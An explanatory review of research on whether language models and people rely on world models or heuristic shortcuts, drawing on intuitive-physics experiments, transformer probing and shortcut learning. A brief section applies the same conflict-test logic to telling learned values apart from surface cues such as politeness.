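# World models or heuristic shortcuts in language models: how to tell them apart, and how the same tests apply to values

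## The question and the terms it needs

A world model is an internal representation of some part of the world, including its variables and how they relate, that a system uses to produce its answers, even when conditions change. *Intuitive Physics* (Ullman, 2026), an encyclopedia entry on how people predict the motion of everyday objects, traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's writing of 1943. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have world models. When such a program correctly answers a question about a board game or a falling object, it may be using a representation of how the game or object works, or it may be using rules of thumb that give the right answer in familiar cases and fail in strange ones.

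A tower of toy blocks shows the difference. To judge whether the tower will fall, someone can picture the blocks, imagine gravity acting on them and see where they end up. Or they can glance at the height and apply a rule that Ullman words as "If it's tall, it'll fall." The rule is faster, and it is often right because tall towers tend to be less stable. Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum noted this tendency in *Internal physics models guide probabilistic judgments about object dynamics* (2011), when they tested people on such towers.

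| | The tower is unstable | The tower is stable |
|---|---|---|
| **Tall** | Imagined motion: falls. Height rule: falls. | Imagined motion: stands. Height rule: falls. |
| **Short** | Imagined motion: falls. Height rule: stands. | Imagined motion: stands. Height rule: stands. |

Both methods correctly judge tall unstable towers and short stable ones, so only tall stable towers and short unstable ones show which method a person is using. A conflict test uses cases like these, where the structural account and the heuristic give different answers. Suppose a set of 100 towers contains 45 tall unstable ones, 45 short stable ones, five tall stable ones and five short unstable ones. Perfect imagination would score 100 and the height rule 90, and an observer could easily attribute the ten errors to carelessness. On the ten conflict cases alone, imagination would score ten and the height rule zero.

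The table assumes that imagination gets the physics right, but people's imagination isn't quite accurate. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, showed people a tower that stands, although most slightly different arrangements of its blocks would collapse. Their computer simulation, which allowed for errors in seeing where the blocks are, predicted a near-certain fall, and people rated the tower among the least stable in the set. Huang and Liu (2024), in *A stochastic world model on gravity for stability inference*, produced a bias against tall stacks in a simulation with no height rule by letting the direction of gravity vary around the vertical. So a person who distrusts tall towers may still be simulating. The tester has to work out what a noisy simulation would predict for each tower, or keep all the towers at one height,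 as Hamrick and colleagues did in one condition, so that the height rule predicts the same result for all of them.

### State, simulation, heuristic and exact shortcut

The state of a situation is the set of facts that settle what can happen next, such as the position of every disc on a board. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write the idea as

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

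where q_t is the state at time t, σ_t is the latest input, and δ, the transition function, is the rulebook that turns the old state and the input into the new state. Nothing earlier matters once the current state is known. Their simplest example is a single bit that some inputs flip and others leave alone. A lamp with one push-button works the same way: the state is on or off, and at each moment somebody either presses the button or doesn't.

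Simulation means updating a represented state step by step, so that each intermediate result represents a possible state of the world. Simulating the lamp means going through the inputs in order and switching the imagined lamp on or off at every press. For the blocks, Battaglia and colleagues' program applies simple physical rules over a short interval, then repeats from the result.

Ullman points out that many step-by-step computations are not simulations, because the intermediate steps of a simulation must also match stages of the process being simulated. A program can store an object as a table of coordinates and rotate it by switching the table's rows and columns. The first table describes the object before the turn and the last describes it afterwards, but the half-switched tables in between match no position that the object passes through. Evidence that a system works in steps is therefore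 weak evidence of simulation until somebody shows what the steps represent.

A heuristic is a simple rule that links a surface feature to an answer and is often right, but only within a limited range. If people rarely touch the button, so that most records contain one press or none, the rule "any press means the lamp is on" will nearly always be correct, but it fails at the second press.

A better way to avoid the work is to count the presses. If the lamp starts off, an odd number of presses means it ends up on, and an even number means it ends up off. This is an exact shortcut, a computation that skips the step-by-step process yet gives the right answer on every input in its range. The counting can happen in any order, or all at once, and nothing represents the lamp's state partway through the sequence. Liu and colleagues proved that efficient shortcuts exist for every system with a finite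 number of states.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use "shortcut" differently, for a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under changed conditions, which is a heuristic in the sense above. An exact shortcut that a network has only partly learned can fail in the same way. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the flipping bit, with flips making up half the inputs, accuracy dropped as the share of flips in the test sequences moved away from half. They think it likely that the networks count the flips and then convert the count to odd or even, and that they learned the conversion only for counts that were common in training.

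A system with a world model doesn't have to simulate. It can represent the state and reach its answer by an exact shortcut.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Kenneth Li's 2023 article in The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, describes training as a guessing game in which the model sees part of a text and guesses what follows. Each result leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes. Nobody gives it the rules of grammar or chess. If it develops a representation of a chessboard, it does so because the representation helps it guess.

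Most language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token in the text, updates it using information from other tokens, and passes it to the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations, and any world model would have to show up in them. Researchers look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen fact from the activations. They can also make an edit, a deliberate change to the activations, and check whether the output changes to match the fact the activations now represent.

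A transformer has few layers compared with the length of its text. Liu and colleagues mention transformers with as few as six layers for texts of thousands of tokens, so a single pass cannot use a separate layer for each step of a long sequence. The model must either skip steps or write out intermediate results as text and read them back, which is called chain of thought.

The training distribution is the range of cases in a model's training data and how often each occurs. For example, if every tower in the data is either tall and unstable or short and stable, tall stable towers and short unstable ones have a frequency of zero. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset.

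With activations in hand, the definition of a world model can be made exact enough to test. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start from the world W and an observation process α that turns it into the network's input. The network's early layers, f₁, turn that input into activations. The network contains a world model M if

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

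where φ is an understandable function that reads a description M directly off the world, and g is a simple function, often a linear one, that reads the same description off the activations. In a board game, φ looks at the board and notes the discs. If g can produce the same notes from the activations of a network that has seen only a list of moves, the equation holds.

The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because the input may already contain the description in plain form, or the task may require it as the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude both cases. They also add a causal condition, that the represented description must affect the network's output, because a network could represent the board perfectly and never use that representation.

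*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, uses a stricter definition from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by acting and collecting rewards. Under this definition, a world model predicts how an environment will change and how the change depends on an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only a representation of the current state. The survey agrees with them that the model can leave out most of the world's detail, provided it keeps what prediction and control require.

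### Why a good score does not settle the question

The usual way to test a trained model is to measure its accuracy on data held back from training. This detects a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a heuristic that works across the whole training distribution, because the held-out examples come from the same distribution.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A network could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels, or location. All three also work on new pictures made the same way, and nothing in the training data indicated that shape was the intended rule. The network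 had learned location, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

In general, if two rules give different answers on a share p of the cases in a distribution, their accuracies on that distribution can differ by at most p. When p is zero, they score the same on a held-out set of any size drawn from it. Which rule the network adopts then depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when several fit the data.

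Chance in training also affects how a model generalizes. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, all 100 copies had accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs of sentences in which the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." A rule based only on shared words gets every such pair wrong. On these pairs, however, the copies' accuracies ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

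*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks. The two networks in each pair had different training histories and then received the same further training. In 16 pairs they reached matching accuracy, but their internal representations still differed measurably, and they disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions. This is modest evidence for this report's question, since two networks can represent a subject differently without either relying on a heuristic. But it does show that a matching score reveals little about the computation behind it.

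Even a perfect score on every possible input would not show that a program has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a program that looks up the next tic-tac-toe board position in a stored table of move sequences. It never makes a mistake, but it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game. Conflict tests can't reveal the lookup table because the program is right on every input, so someone has to examine how it works internally.

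### Partial and mixed models

The answer can fall between yes and no. A world model can be partial, used for some kinds of input and not others, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. A world model can also be approximate. If a probe reads the state correctly much more often than chance but far from always, that is evidence of some representation, and heuristics may account for the rest of the system's behaviour.

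Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found a mixture of this sort. They trained language models to track the order of three or five objects through as many as 100 reshufflings. Some models combined neighbouring reshufflings into one, then combined the results, and so on through successive layers. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible final orders, then found the remainder by a similar process of combination. The researchers found no sign of step-by-step simulation in either group. Both groups were nearly perfect on sequences up to roughly the length used in training. On longer sequences, the models that didn't use the odd-or-even feature were generally more accurate. In some cases, two models ended up in different groups only because they saw the training examples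 in a different order.

People seem to mix methods too. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) reports that simulation matched human judgements well in simple scenes, but a linear rule matched them better once the simulation would have had to run past a certain length. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) argue in *Integrating heuristic and simulation-based reasoning in intuitive physics* that general physical reasoning requires both simulation and heuristics. For a person or a program, we therefore need to establish which inputs the world model covers, how accurate it is on them, and what the system uses for other inputs.

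### The same question about values

Developers fine-tune language models towards answers that people approve of, and these answers tend to share surface features, such as a courteous tone or a word of caution. A surface correlate is a feature that accompanied approval in training but didn't make the answers right. Training may give a model an internalised value, meaning a disposition to make choices that follow the thing valued even when the usual surface cues are changed or removed, or it may leave the model with little more than the correlate. Kenneth Li wrote in The Gradient that it is difficult to align a model with human values without knowing whether it has learned more than surface statistics. The tower table applies here too. If the value is honesty and the correlate is politeness, polite honest answers and rude dishonest ones fit both explanations, so a test needs rude honest answers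 and polite dishonest ones to distinguish them.

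## Human experiments: do physical judgements fit a simulation or a simple rule?

Psychologists had this argument about people long before anyone had it about language models. One of their main test cases was a collision between two balls. An observer watches ball a hit ball b and says which is heavier. A collision leaves total momentum (mass times velocity, summed over both balls) unchanged, so the velocities settle the answer:

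m_a / m_b = (v_b − u_b) / (u_a − v_a)

Here m is a ball's mass, u its velocity before the collision and v its velocity afterwards. Suppose ball a rolls at speed 10 into ball b, which is at rest and twice as heavy, and the collision loses no energy. Ball a bounces back at 3.3 and ball b moves off at 6.7. The formula gives 6.7 / (10 + 3.3), or one half, which is the correct ratio of a's mass to b's.

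Gilden and Proffitt (1989), in *Understanding Collision Dynamics*, argued that people instead rely on two visible cues. The ball that leaves faster seems lighter, and so does the ball that the collision deflects more, especially if it bounces backwards. In the example, the speed cue gives the wrong answer for the lighter ball, b, and the bounce cue gives the right one, a. If the masses are swapped, ball a carries on forwards at 3.3 and b leaves at 13.3, so the speed cue is right. In head-on collisions that lose no energy, the struck ball leaves faster unless it is more than three times as heavy as the other, so the speed cue fails whenever the struck ball is heavier but less than three times as heavy.

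Gilden and Proffitt showed 24 students discs colliding on a screen. When the incoming disc was heavier, which made the speed cue correct, 87% of answers were right. When it was lighter, 60% were. In another condition, they hid the incoming disc until the moment of impact, which made a bounce harder to notice. Accuracy was then 94% when the incoming disc was heavier and 42% when it was lighter. Guessing would give 50%, so the observers who scored 42% were probably following a misleading cue.

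In a second experiment, with 12 students, accuracy was 83% when only one cue was striking and that cue was correct. It fell to 62% when both cues were striking and disagreed. The discs in the 62% group were also closer in mass than those in the group where only the bounce was striking. This may explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it, because students scored 77% on discs with fairly similar mass ratios when neither cue stood out.

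### The right physics with blurred vision

Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths (2013), in *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects*, replied that someone applying the correct physics to imprecise measurements would make similar errors. Their "noisy Newton" model receives velocities with random errors that grow with speed. It also starts with assumptions, such as that slow movement is more common than fast. It uses Newton's laws to calculate the probability of each combination of masses given those velocities, and outputs the probability that object a is heavier.

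The momentum equation can be rearranged to say that a is heavier exactly when v_a + v_b is greater than u_a + u_b. If ball b starts at rest, the difference between the two sums is

u_a (1 + e) (m_a − m_b) / (m_a + m_b)

where e measures how bouncy the collision is, from 1 for something like billiard balls to 0 for wet clay. An observer with perfect vision only needs the sign of this quantity, and e doesn't affect the sign. An observer with blurred vision needs the quantity to be large. Lowering e from 1 to 0.1 cuts it almost by half, so the same blur produces more wrong answers. People do get worse as collisions get less bouncy.

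People also tend to think that the ball that was moving first is heavier. In the model, the expectation of slow movement pulls the estimated velocities towards zero, and more strongly before the collision, because Newton's laws allow a wider spread of velocities afterwards. The sum before the collision therefore looks too small, and ball a looks too heavy. In the researchers' own experiment, with e at 0.1, people judged the objects equally heavy when the one moving first had only about 27% of the other's mass, although that estimate is very uncertain.

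Sanborn and colleagues compared the cue model with noisy Newton, using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The cue model scored 1,437 in one experiment and 2,522 in the other, while noisy Newton scored 1,398 and 2,011. In the least bouncy collisions, people chose the moving object more often as its mass increased, and no setting of the cue model could reproduce this pattern.

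So errors that looked like proof of simple rules fit correct physics at least as well. Sanborn (2014), in *Testing Bayesian and heuristic predictions of mass judgments of colliding objects*, then ran a conflict test. He made one of the two objects vanish at the moment of impact. With only one final speed left there is nothing to compare, so the cue model has to guess. Noisy Newton can still use the remaining velocities. The 42 participants were right between 62% and 68% of the time, depending on which object vanished and how. The model also predicted that bouncier collisions would make people favour the moving object when that object vanished, and do the opposite when the struck one did. Both happened. (With both objects visible, the usual effect of bounciness failed to appear, which neither model had predicted.)

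This is good evidence against the cue model, but it doesn't establish Newtonian reasoning. Sanborn found that a weighted sum of the visible velocities, with no masses or laws of motion, reproduced all the main effects. The weights were 0.85 and 0.78 on the final velocities and −0.10 on the initial velocity, though he notes that it's hard to see why anyone would learn them. A third model, which compares each new collision with 50 remembered ones, also matched the data.

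### Simulating a tower of blocks

Fifty memories may be enough to judge a collision between two balls. But Smith, Hamrick and colleagues point out in *Intuitive physics as probabilistic inference* that a stack of blocks can take far too many shapes for people to rely on memories in this way, yet people can judge stacks they have never seen. The simulation model of Battaglia and colleagues applies directly to stacks.

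The model starts from the true positions of the blocks and shifts each one at random, typically by about 20% of the length of its shorter side, to stand for errors in seeing. It then runs a physics engine, the kind of software that moves objects around in video games, with gravity, friction and a random push about as strong as a light tap. At the end of the run it counts how many blocks have fallen. It repeats all this with new random errors and averages the results. Ten runs on a tower of ten blocks might turn out like this:

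| Number of runs | Blocks that fall in each |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 9 |

In total, 36 of 100 blocks fall, so the model's answer is 0.36. The model averages the share of blocks that fall in each run, rather than counting the seven runs out of ten in which something falls. If the tower really stands, one run from the exact positions with no push would give zero. The model gives a graded answer because its runs include errors in seeing and imagined pushes. Someone who imagined only three runs would have about a 3% chance of seeing nothing fall, and so of calling the tower perfectly safe. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people use about three to seven runs, based on how much people's answers varied when they saw the same tower again.

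The researchers tested the model on five tasks, with 10 to 13 people in each. People rated how likely towers were to fall, or predicted the direction of the fall, first with identical blocks and then with a mixture of heavy and light ones. In the last task, they imagined somebody bumping a table covered with red and yellow blocks, and judged whether more red or yellow blocks would fall on the floor. Some tables had obstacles along the edges. The table below gives the correlations between the model's answers and people's average answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column is for versions of the model with something removed.

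| Task | Full simulation | Reduced simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Will it fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 (no random errors or pushes) |
| Which way will it fall? | 0.80 | 0.61 (no random errors or pushes) |
| Will it fall? Heavy and light blocks | 0.80 | 0.63 (ignores weight) |
| Which way? Heavy and light blocks | 0.78 | 0.41 (ignores weight) |
| Which colour falls? Bump from any side | 0.89 | 0.68 (ignores obstacles) |
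| Which colour falls? Bump from a known side | 0.86 | 0.64 (ignores obstacles) |

The rival account was that people combine geometric features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks, without considering how anything moves. Battaglia and colleagues fitted such combinations to people's answers, tailoring them to each task. The simulation kept its settings from the first task, apart from changes the new tasks required, such as a weight ratio and stronger bumps. Although this gave the geometric rules an advantage, they predicted people's answers less well than the simulation did on all five tasks, sometimes far less well, and also in a follow-up where all the towers had the same height.

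The best evidence in the study comes from the mixed-weight towers, which were paired so that both had exactly the same shape and differed only in which blocks were heavy. A rule that uses only shape must give the same answer for both towers in a pair. People gave different answers, and when they judged whether the tower would fall, the differences correlated at 0.73 with the model's. Shape-only rules therefore fail this conflict test, but a rule that used the weights to locate a stack's centre of mass could still pass.

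### Other methods that fit

In *Learning Physical Intuition of Block Towers by Example* (2016), Lerer, Gross and Fergus built PhysNet, a competing model that doesn't simulate. It is a feed-forward network. Information passes through its layers once, from picture to answer, with no loop for stepping a scene forward. They trained it on computer-generated towers of two to four blocks, from a set of 180,000. It judged 89% of new generated towers correctly, better than the best of ten human subjects, and 67% of real wooden ones, about the same as people.

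PhysNet's confidence that a tower would fall correlated with people's at 0.69 on the real towers and 0.45 on the generated ones. The true outcomes correlated with people's judgements slightly less, at 0.60 and 0.41. A version trained without four-block towers still got 77% of them right, compared with 85% for the full version. PhysNet could also produce pictures of where the blocks would be after one, two and four seconds in a single pass, so a system can display the stages of a fall without working out each one from the last.

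PhysNet may still have a world model, since a world model doesn't have to run simulations. Lerer and colleagues covered parts of the pictures with a grey patch and found that the network's answer depended mainly on unstable joints and on the blocks that kept a tower up. This shows which parts of the picture the network uses, but not what the network represents.

The 0.69 for PhysNet and the 0.92 for the simulation come from different towers and different people, so they can't be compared directly. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Approximate Probabilistic Simulation and Deep Neural Networks*, ran both kinds of model on the same four-block towers. The percentages of correct answers were:

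| | Stable towers | Unstable towers | All towers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0 | 92.9 | 65.5 |
| Simulation | 40.7 | 99.0 | 70.3 |
| Small network, 1,000 training pictures | 68.0 | 69.3 | 68.7 |
| Small network, 200,000 training pictures | 91.3 | 89.0 | 90.1 |

The network with less training closely matches people in the last column, but the other two columns show that its errors are different. People and the simulation call most stable towers unstable and rarely call unstable ones stable, while the network makes both mistakes about equally often. The researchers chose the simulation's noise level to match people, which makes its success less impressive, but cutting the networks' training data didn't produce the same lopsided errors.

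A better rule than height weakens this evidence for simulation. *Shared Representations of Stability in Humans, Supervised, & Unsupervised Neural Networks* (Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez, 2019) tested 81 people on towers of two to six equal blocks, with one block at each level. For each block, the study measured the distance from its centre to the centre of everything above it, then took the largest of these distances. The tower falls if that distance is more than half a block's width and stands otherwise, so the rule is an exact shortcut for these towers. The distance alone explained 91.6% of the variance in people's answers.

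Zhang and colleagues had used the same distance to rank their towers by how unstable they look. Someone who read this distance off the picture and, to be safe, called a tower unstable whenever it was at least 0.3 of a block's width would misjudge only stable towers, which is the same one-sided pattern of errors that seemed to point to simulation.

The two accounts are hard to separate here because their predictions are so similar. The further a block's load is off centre, the more of the noisy runs end in a fall. When predictions overlap, a good fit for one account brings a good fit for the other. The simulation correlated with people at 0.92. If some rule's predictions correlate with the simulation's at 0.9 on those towers, its correlation with people can't be lower than

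0.9 × 0.92 − √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.92²)) ≈ 0.66

whatever goes on in people's heads. A correlation of 0.66 or more would look like a respectable result for the rule, although it might come entirely from the rule's resemblance to the simulation. The same is true the other way round.

A good fit to one kind of judgement therefore doesn't identify the mechanism, but good fits across several kinds are stronger evidence. Conwell's distance can't be used to predict which colour of block will fall off a bumped table, whereas Battaglia and colleagues' model predicts this with the same simulation method it uses for other judgements. But *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that reasoning from rules might be just as flexible, provided the rules describe physical behaviour in general rather than one type of scene.

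People seem to pick up visual signs of stability without simulating anything. Aulet, Konuk and Cantlon (2024), in *Humans and deep neural networks can use perceptual features*, showed ten adults a picture of an upside-down tower, then asked which of two pictures was identical to it. The task had nothing to do with falling, and the researchers turned the towers over to make simulation unlikely. Participants were still slower when the towers in the two pictures were both stable or both unstable. The sample is tiny, and the result shows only that these signs are available to people, not that people rely on them when they judge whether a tower will fall.

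### Response time

Response times can help show whether people are running a simulation or using a simple rule, even when their answers don't. If someone imagines an object turning through every angle on the way to its final position, a larger turn should take more time. If they compare two measurements instead, the angle shouldn't affect the time much.

Daniel Schwartz and John Black tested this with gears in *Analog Imagery in Mental Model Reasoning* (1996). People saw a still picture of two touching gears of different sizes, each with a mark on it, and judged whether the marks would meet if the gears turned inwards. They could picture both gears turning, or they could use the rule that the marks meet only if they are equally far from the contact point along the rim, because touching gears move the same length of rim past that point. For example, if the gears have radii of 3 and 2, a mark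 60 degrees from the contact point on the large gear will meet a mark 90 degrees from it on the small gear, because both are about 3.14 units away along the rim. It won't meet a mark at 60 degrees on the small gear, which is only about 2.09 units away.

In the first experiment, response time rose in a straight line with the angle, as expected if people were turning the gears in their heads. In the second, Schwartz and Black found that people could also solve the problem by visual comparison, and could switch methods when told to. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) summarises the data as showing that response time under the comparison method was largely independent of the angle. Realistic drawings of the gears encouraged people to imagine the surfaces moving together, while schematic drawings encouraged them to compare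 angles or diameters.

This evidence separates two methods that can give identical answers, which accuracy scores can't do. But response times aren't always conclusive. Smith and colleagues discuss a related task in which people work out how turning one gear affects another further down a chain. People take longer when there are more gears in between. They could be imagining the whole chain in motion, or reasoning in words that the first gear turns the second backwards, the second turns the third forwards, and so on. Both methods take more steps for a longer chain, so the times can't show which one people used.

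Some people then discover a rule that makes the steps unnecessary. In a simple chain, neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so every odd-numbered gear turns the same way as the first, which is the same odd-or-even shortcut as for the lamp. In *Shuttling Between Depictive Models and Abstract Rules*, Schwartz and Black describe people imagining the gears, noticing a pattern in what they imagine, and turning it into a number rule that lets them answer later problems without simulating.

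A single pass through a transformer has no direct equivalent of response time, because the number of layers is fixed. A researcher could count the tokens in a written chain of thought, but would still have to find out what the steps stand for.

### The water glasses

Another of Schwartz's tasks asks people which of two glasses has to tilt further before it pours. The glasses have the same height and contain water to the same level, but one is narrower. According to Davis and colleagues' account of his 1999 study, 19 of the 20 people who answered without visualising the glasses were wrong, while people who visualised the tilt did much better.

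The narrow glass has to tilt further. While water still covers the bottom, its surface pivots around the middle of the glass, so it reaches the rim when

tan θ = 2g / d

where θ is the angle of tilt, g the gap between the water and the rim in the upright glass, and d the glass's diameter. With a gap of 3 cm, a glass 4 cm wide pours at about 56 degrees and one 8 cm wide at about 37.

Most people couldn't write that down, but they can come close to it when they tilt a glass by hand. *Inferences through imagined actions* (1999) reports that people were usually wrong when asked outright. When they shut their eyes and tilted each glass until they pictured the water at its edge, they correctly tilted the narrow one further. *Coordinating Actions and Models* adds that this worked even with no water in the glasses, and suggests that people keep an image of the water that changes as the hand moves.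 But people might also have learned how far to tilt a glass from practice at pouring, in which case the movement would depend on something simpler than an image of water.

On either explanation, people had usable knowledge of how the glasses behave but didn't use it to answer the question. A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that someone has no model of the situation, because they may have one and not have used it. Davis and colleagues, however, conclude that when people's errors change with the task but the physical situation stays the same, people are probably using several mechanisms rather than one physics engine.

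## Human experiments: errors that a simulation should not make

Many of the errors people make about moving objects fit a noisy simulation as well as a simple rule. But psychologists have looked for a few errors that should be impossible for anyone who imagines a scene several times and counts the outcomes.

One of them concerns pairs of events. Suppose a pink ball is dropping towards a hole in a lawn, and a cannonball flying across may knock it aside. Someone imagines the scene 20 times, with slightly different positions and speeds each time, and gets these results:

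| | Pink ball ends up on the grass | Pink ball falls in the hole |
|---|---|---|
| **Cannonball hits it** | 7 runs | 3 runs |
| **Cannonball misses** | 2 runs | 8 runs |

The pink ball ends up on the grass in nine runs, so the estimate for that event is 45%. The cannonball also hits it in seven of those nine, so the estimate for both events together is 35%. Every run that counts towards the pair also counts towards the grass alone, which means the pair can never come out higher. Bad physics would change the four numbers in the table but not this relation, which holds for any events A and B:

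P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

This guarantee covers a single set of runs. Someone who answers the two questions at different times will probably imagine new runs for each, and chance can then reverse the order. If the true rates are 45% for the single event and 35% for the pair, and people imagine five runs per question, the pair will come out higher about 26% of the time, lower about 50%, and tied otherwise. So one reversal proves little, but over many people and scenes the pair should still have the lower average. This comparison is an example of a coherence test, which checks whether a system's answers obey relations that hold in any consistent model.

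### The cannonball experiments

People fail this test on other topics too. In a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a woman concerned with social justice. Eighty-five percent rated her more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Broken Physics*, looked for the same error in judgements about the pink ball and the cannonball. Their clips lasted about 0.7 seconds and stopped well before any collision. In the first experiment, 60 people saw eight key scenes twice each, with unrelated questions in between. They rated one time how likely the pink ball was to end up on the grass, and the other time how likely it was to be hit by the cannonball and then end up on the grass.

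The average rating was 37.40% for the single event and 44.69% for the pair. The standard error of the 7.29-point gap was 1.69, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On average over the eight scenes, 72% of participants rated the pair higher. None reported noticing that scenes came up twice, but after the researchers told them, seven claimed they had noticed.

Perhaps people misread the longer question in a way that would make a higher rating correct. If they took "and" to mean "or", they should count every run with a hit or a landing on the grass, which is 12 of the 20 runs in the table above (60%). If they took the question to mean "if the cannonball hits, will the ball end up on the grass?", they should look only at the ten hits and answer 70%.

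The second experiment, with 180 people, therefore compared the original wording with two others. One dropped the word "then". The other asked how likely it was that both things would happen, and mentioned the grass before the collision, which makes either misreading less natural. The overall gap was 7.18 points, and the wording made no detectable difference.

In the third experiment, 100 people judged new kinds of scene:

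| Scene | Single event | Pair of events | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two balls fly out of tubes towards a bucket | Blue ball lands in the bucket: 33.07% | Balls collide and the blue one lands in the bucket: 43.15% | 10.08 |
| One ball flies over an upright tube towards a wall | Ball ends up in the tube: 31.03% | Ball hits the wall and ends up in the tube: 34.73% | 3.70 |
| A standing tower contains a red block of unknown weight | Tower stays up: 40.00% | Red block has a given weight and the tower stays up: 44.77% | 4.77 |

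In the second scene, the ball could reach the tube only by bouncing back off the wall, so the two questions have practically the same correct answer. People still rated the longer one higher. The tower results are also evidence against the "if" reading. The researchers argue that people who assumed the red block's weight should have rated the tower's chances well above 50%, but participants didn't.

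The gaps are small but consistent, and they count against the idea that people simulate everything in a scene and report the share of runs in which an event happens. In follow-up work, Ludwin-Peery found that people who make large errors of this kind about physics aren't especially prone to them on problems like Linda's, which suggests a separate cause. Ludwin-Peery et al. note that people may still simulate properly but combine the results in a biased way. For example, someone might pull every estimate towards 50%, and pull harder after fewer runs. If they imagined fewer runs for the longer question, they could rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone.

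### Lost blocks and reversed events

A step-by-step simulation also has to keep track of every object that can affect the outcome and advance them all through the same time steps. *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people do both.

In the first experiment, the researchers showed 100 people an unstable tower of ten blocks and four pictures of collapsed piles, and asked which pile the tower would leave. One pile was the true result. In the others, the researchers had added, removed, recoloured or reshaped blocks. The standing tower stayed on the screen throughout. People chose correctly in 6.33 of 14 trials on average, while guessing would give 3.5. They were right 69% of the time when the wrong piles were missing three blocks, but only 19% of the time when a block in each wrong pile had changed shape.

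This evidence is weaker than it looks. People could have solved the trials with missing blocks by counting, without any physics, but many evidently didn't. They may have imagined the fall well enough and then compared the pictures badly. The researchers consider this possibility but doubt that someone could simulate a whole tower and be unable to answer questions about one of its blocks.

To test the second requirement, 60 people watched clips of two separate processes, such as two balls each rolling down its own series of ramps. They saw the first two seconds of about ten, then predicted whether the red or the blue object would hit the ground first. On average they got 4.77 of 12 questions right, fewer than the 6 expected from guessing. The scenes were designed to mislead; for instance, the object that would land second was moving faster or had fewer obstacles ahead of it. The researchers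 accept that such scenes are probably rare, but argue that a simulation shouldn't get any of them consistently wrong if the paths are clear.

Blurred vision alone would push people's accuracy towards chance, not below it. But a simulation with a constant error, such as one that makes balls keep their speed for too long, could pick the wrong winner every time. People might also stop simulating after a few seconds and switch to a rule such as "the faster one wins", as the dual-process model of 2025 would suggest for clips this long. *Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) objects more generally that the requirements of simulation seem incompatible with what psychologists know about the mind. For example, Davis and colleagues note that people can keep track of only a few items at once.

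### Simulating only part of the scene

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, accept the cannonball results but argue that these rule out only a full simulation, in which people mentally move every object forward in time. In their view, people simulate only the objects they consider relevant, so they sometimes leave out the cannonball when a question mentions only the pink ball, but include both when the question mentions both.

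The 20 imagined runs show how this can produce the error. In the ten runs where the cannonball missed, the pink ball reached the grass twice. So someone who leaves out the cannonball would answer about 20% for the grass alone, then 35% for the pair when the question mentions the cannonball. Both answers would come from sound simulations, one of a scene without the cannonball and the other of a scene with it.

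Bass and colleagues write this as

P(grass) = s[h g₁ + (1 − h) g₀] + (1 − s) g₀

P(hit and grass) = h g₁

where s is the probability that people simulate the cannonball when the question doesn't mention it, h is the probability of a hit, g₁ is the probability that the pink ball ends up on the grass after a hit, and g₀ is the same probability without one. Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gap:

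gap = (1 − s) h g₁ − (1 − s h) g₀

If people always simulate the cannonball, s is 1 and the gap can't be positive. If they sometimes leave it out, the gap is positive when g₀ is small enough, for example when the pink ball starts directly over the hole and only a hit can put it on the grass.

To test this, they showed 60 people 15 scenes that combined five starting positions for the pink ball with three paths for the cannonball. Participants also estimated h, g₁ and g₀ for each scene, so s was the only number to fit. Its best value was 0.87 (plausible range 0.79 to 0.95). The predicted gaps correlated with people's gaps at 0.91. Over all 15 scenes, people rated the pair 5.9 points lower than the single event, so there was no fallacy. In the four scenes most like the original ones, they rated it 9.0 points higher. As predicted, the gap grew when the cannonball was on a more direct course and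 shrank as the pink ball started further from the hole.

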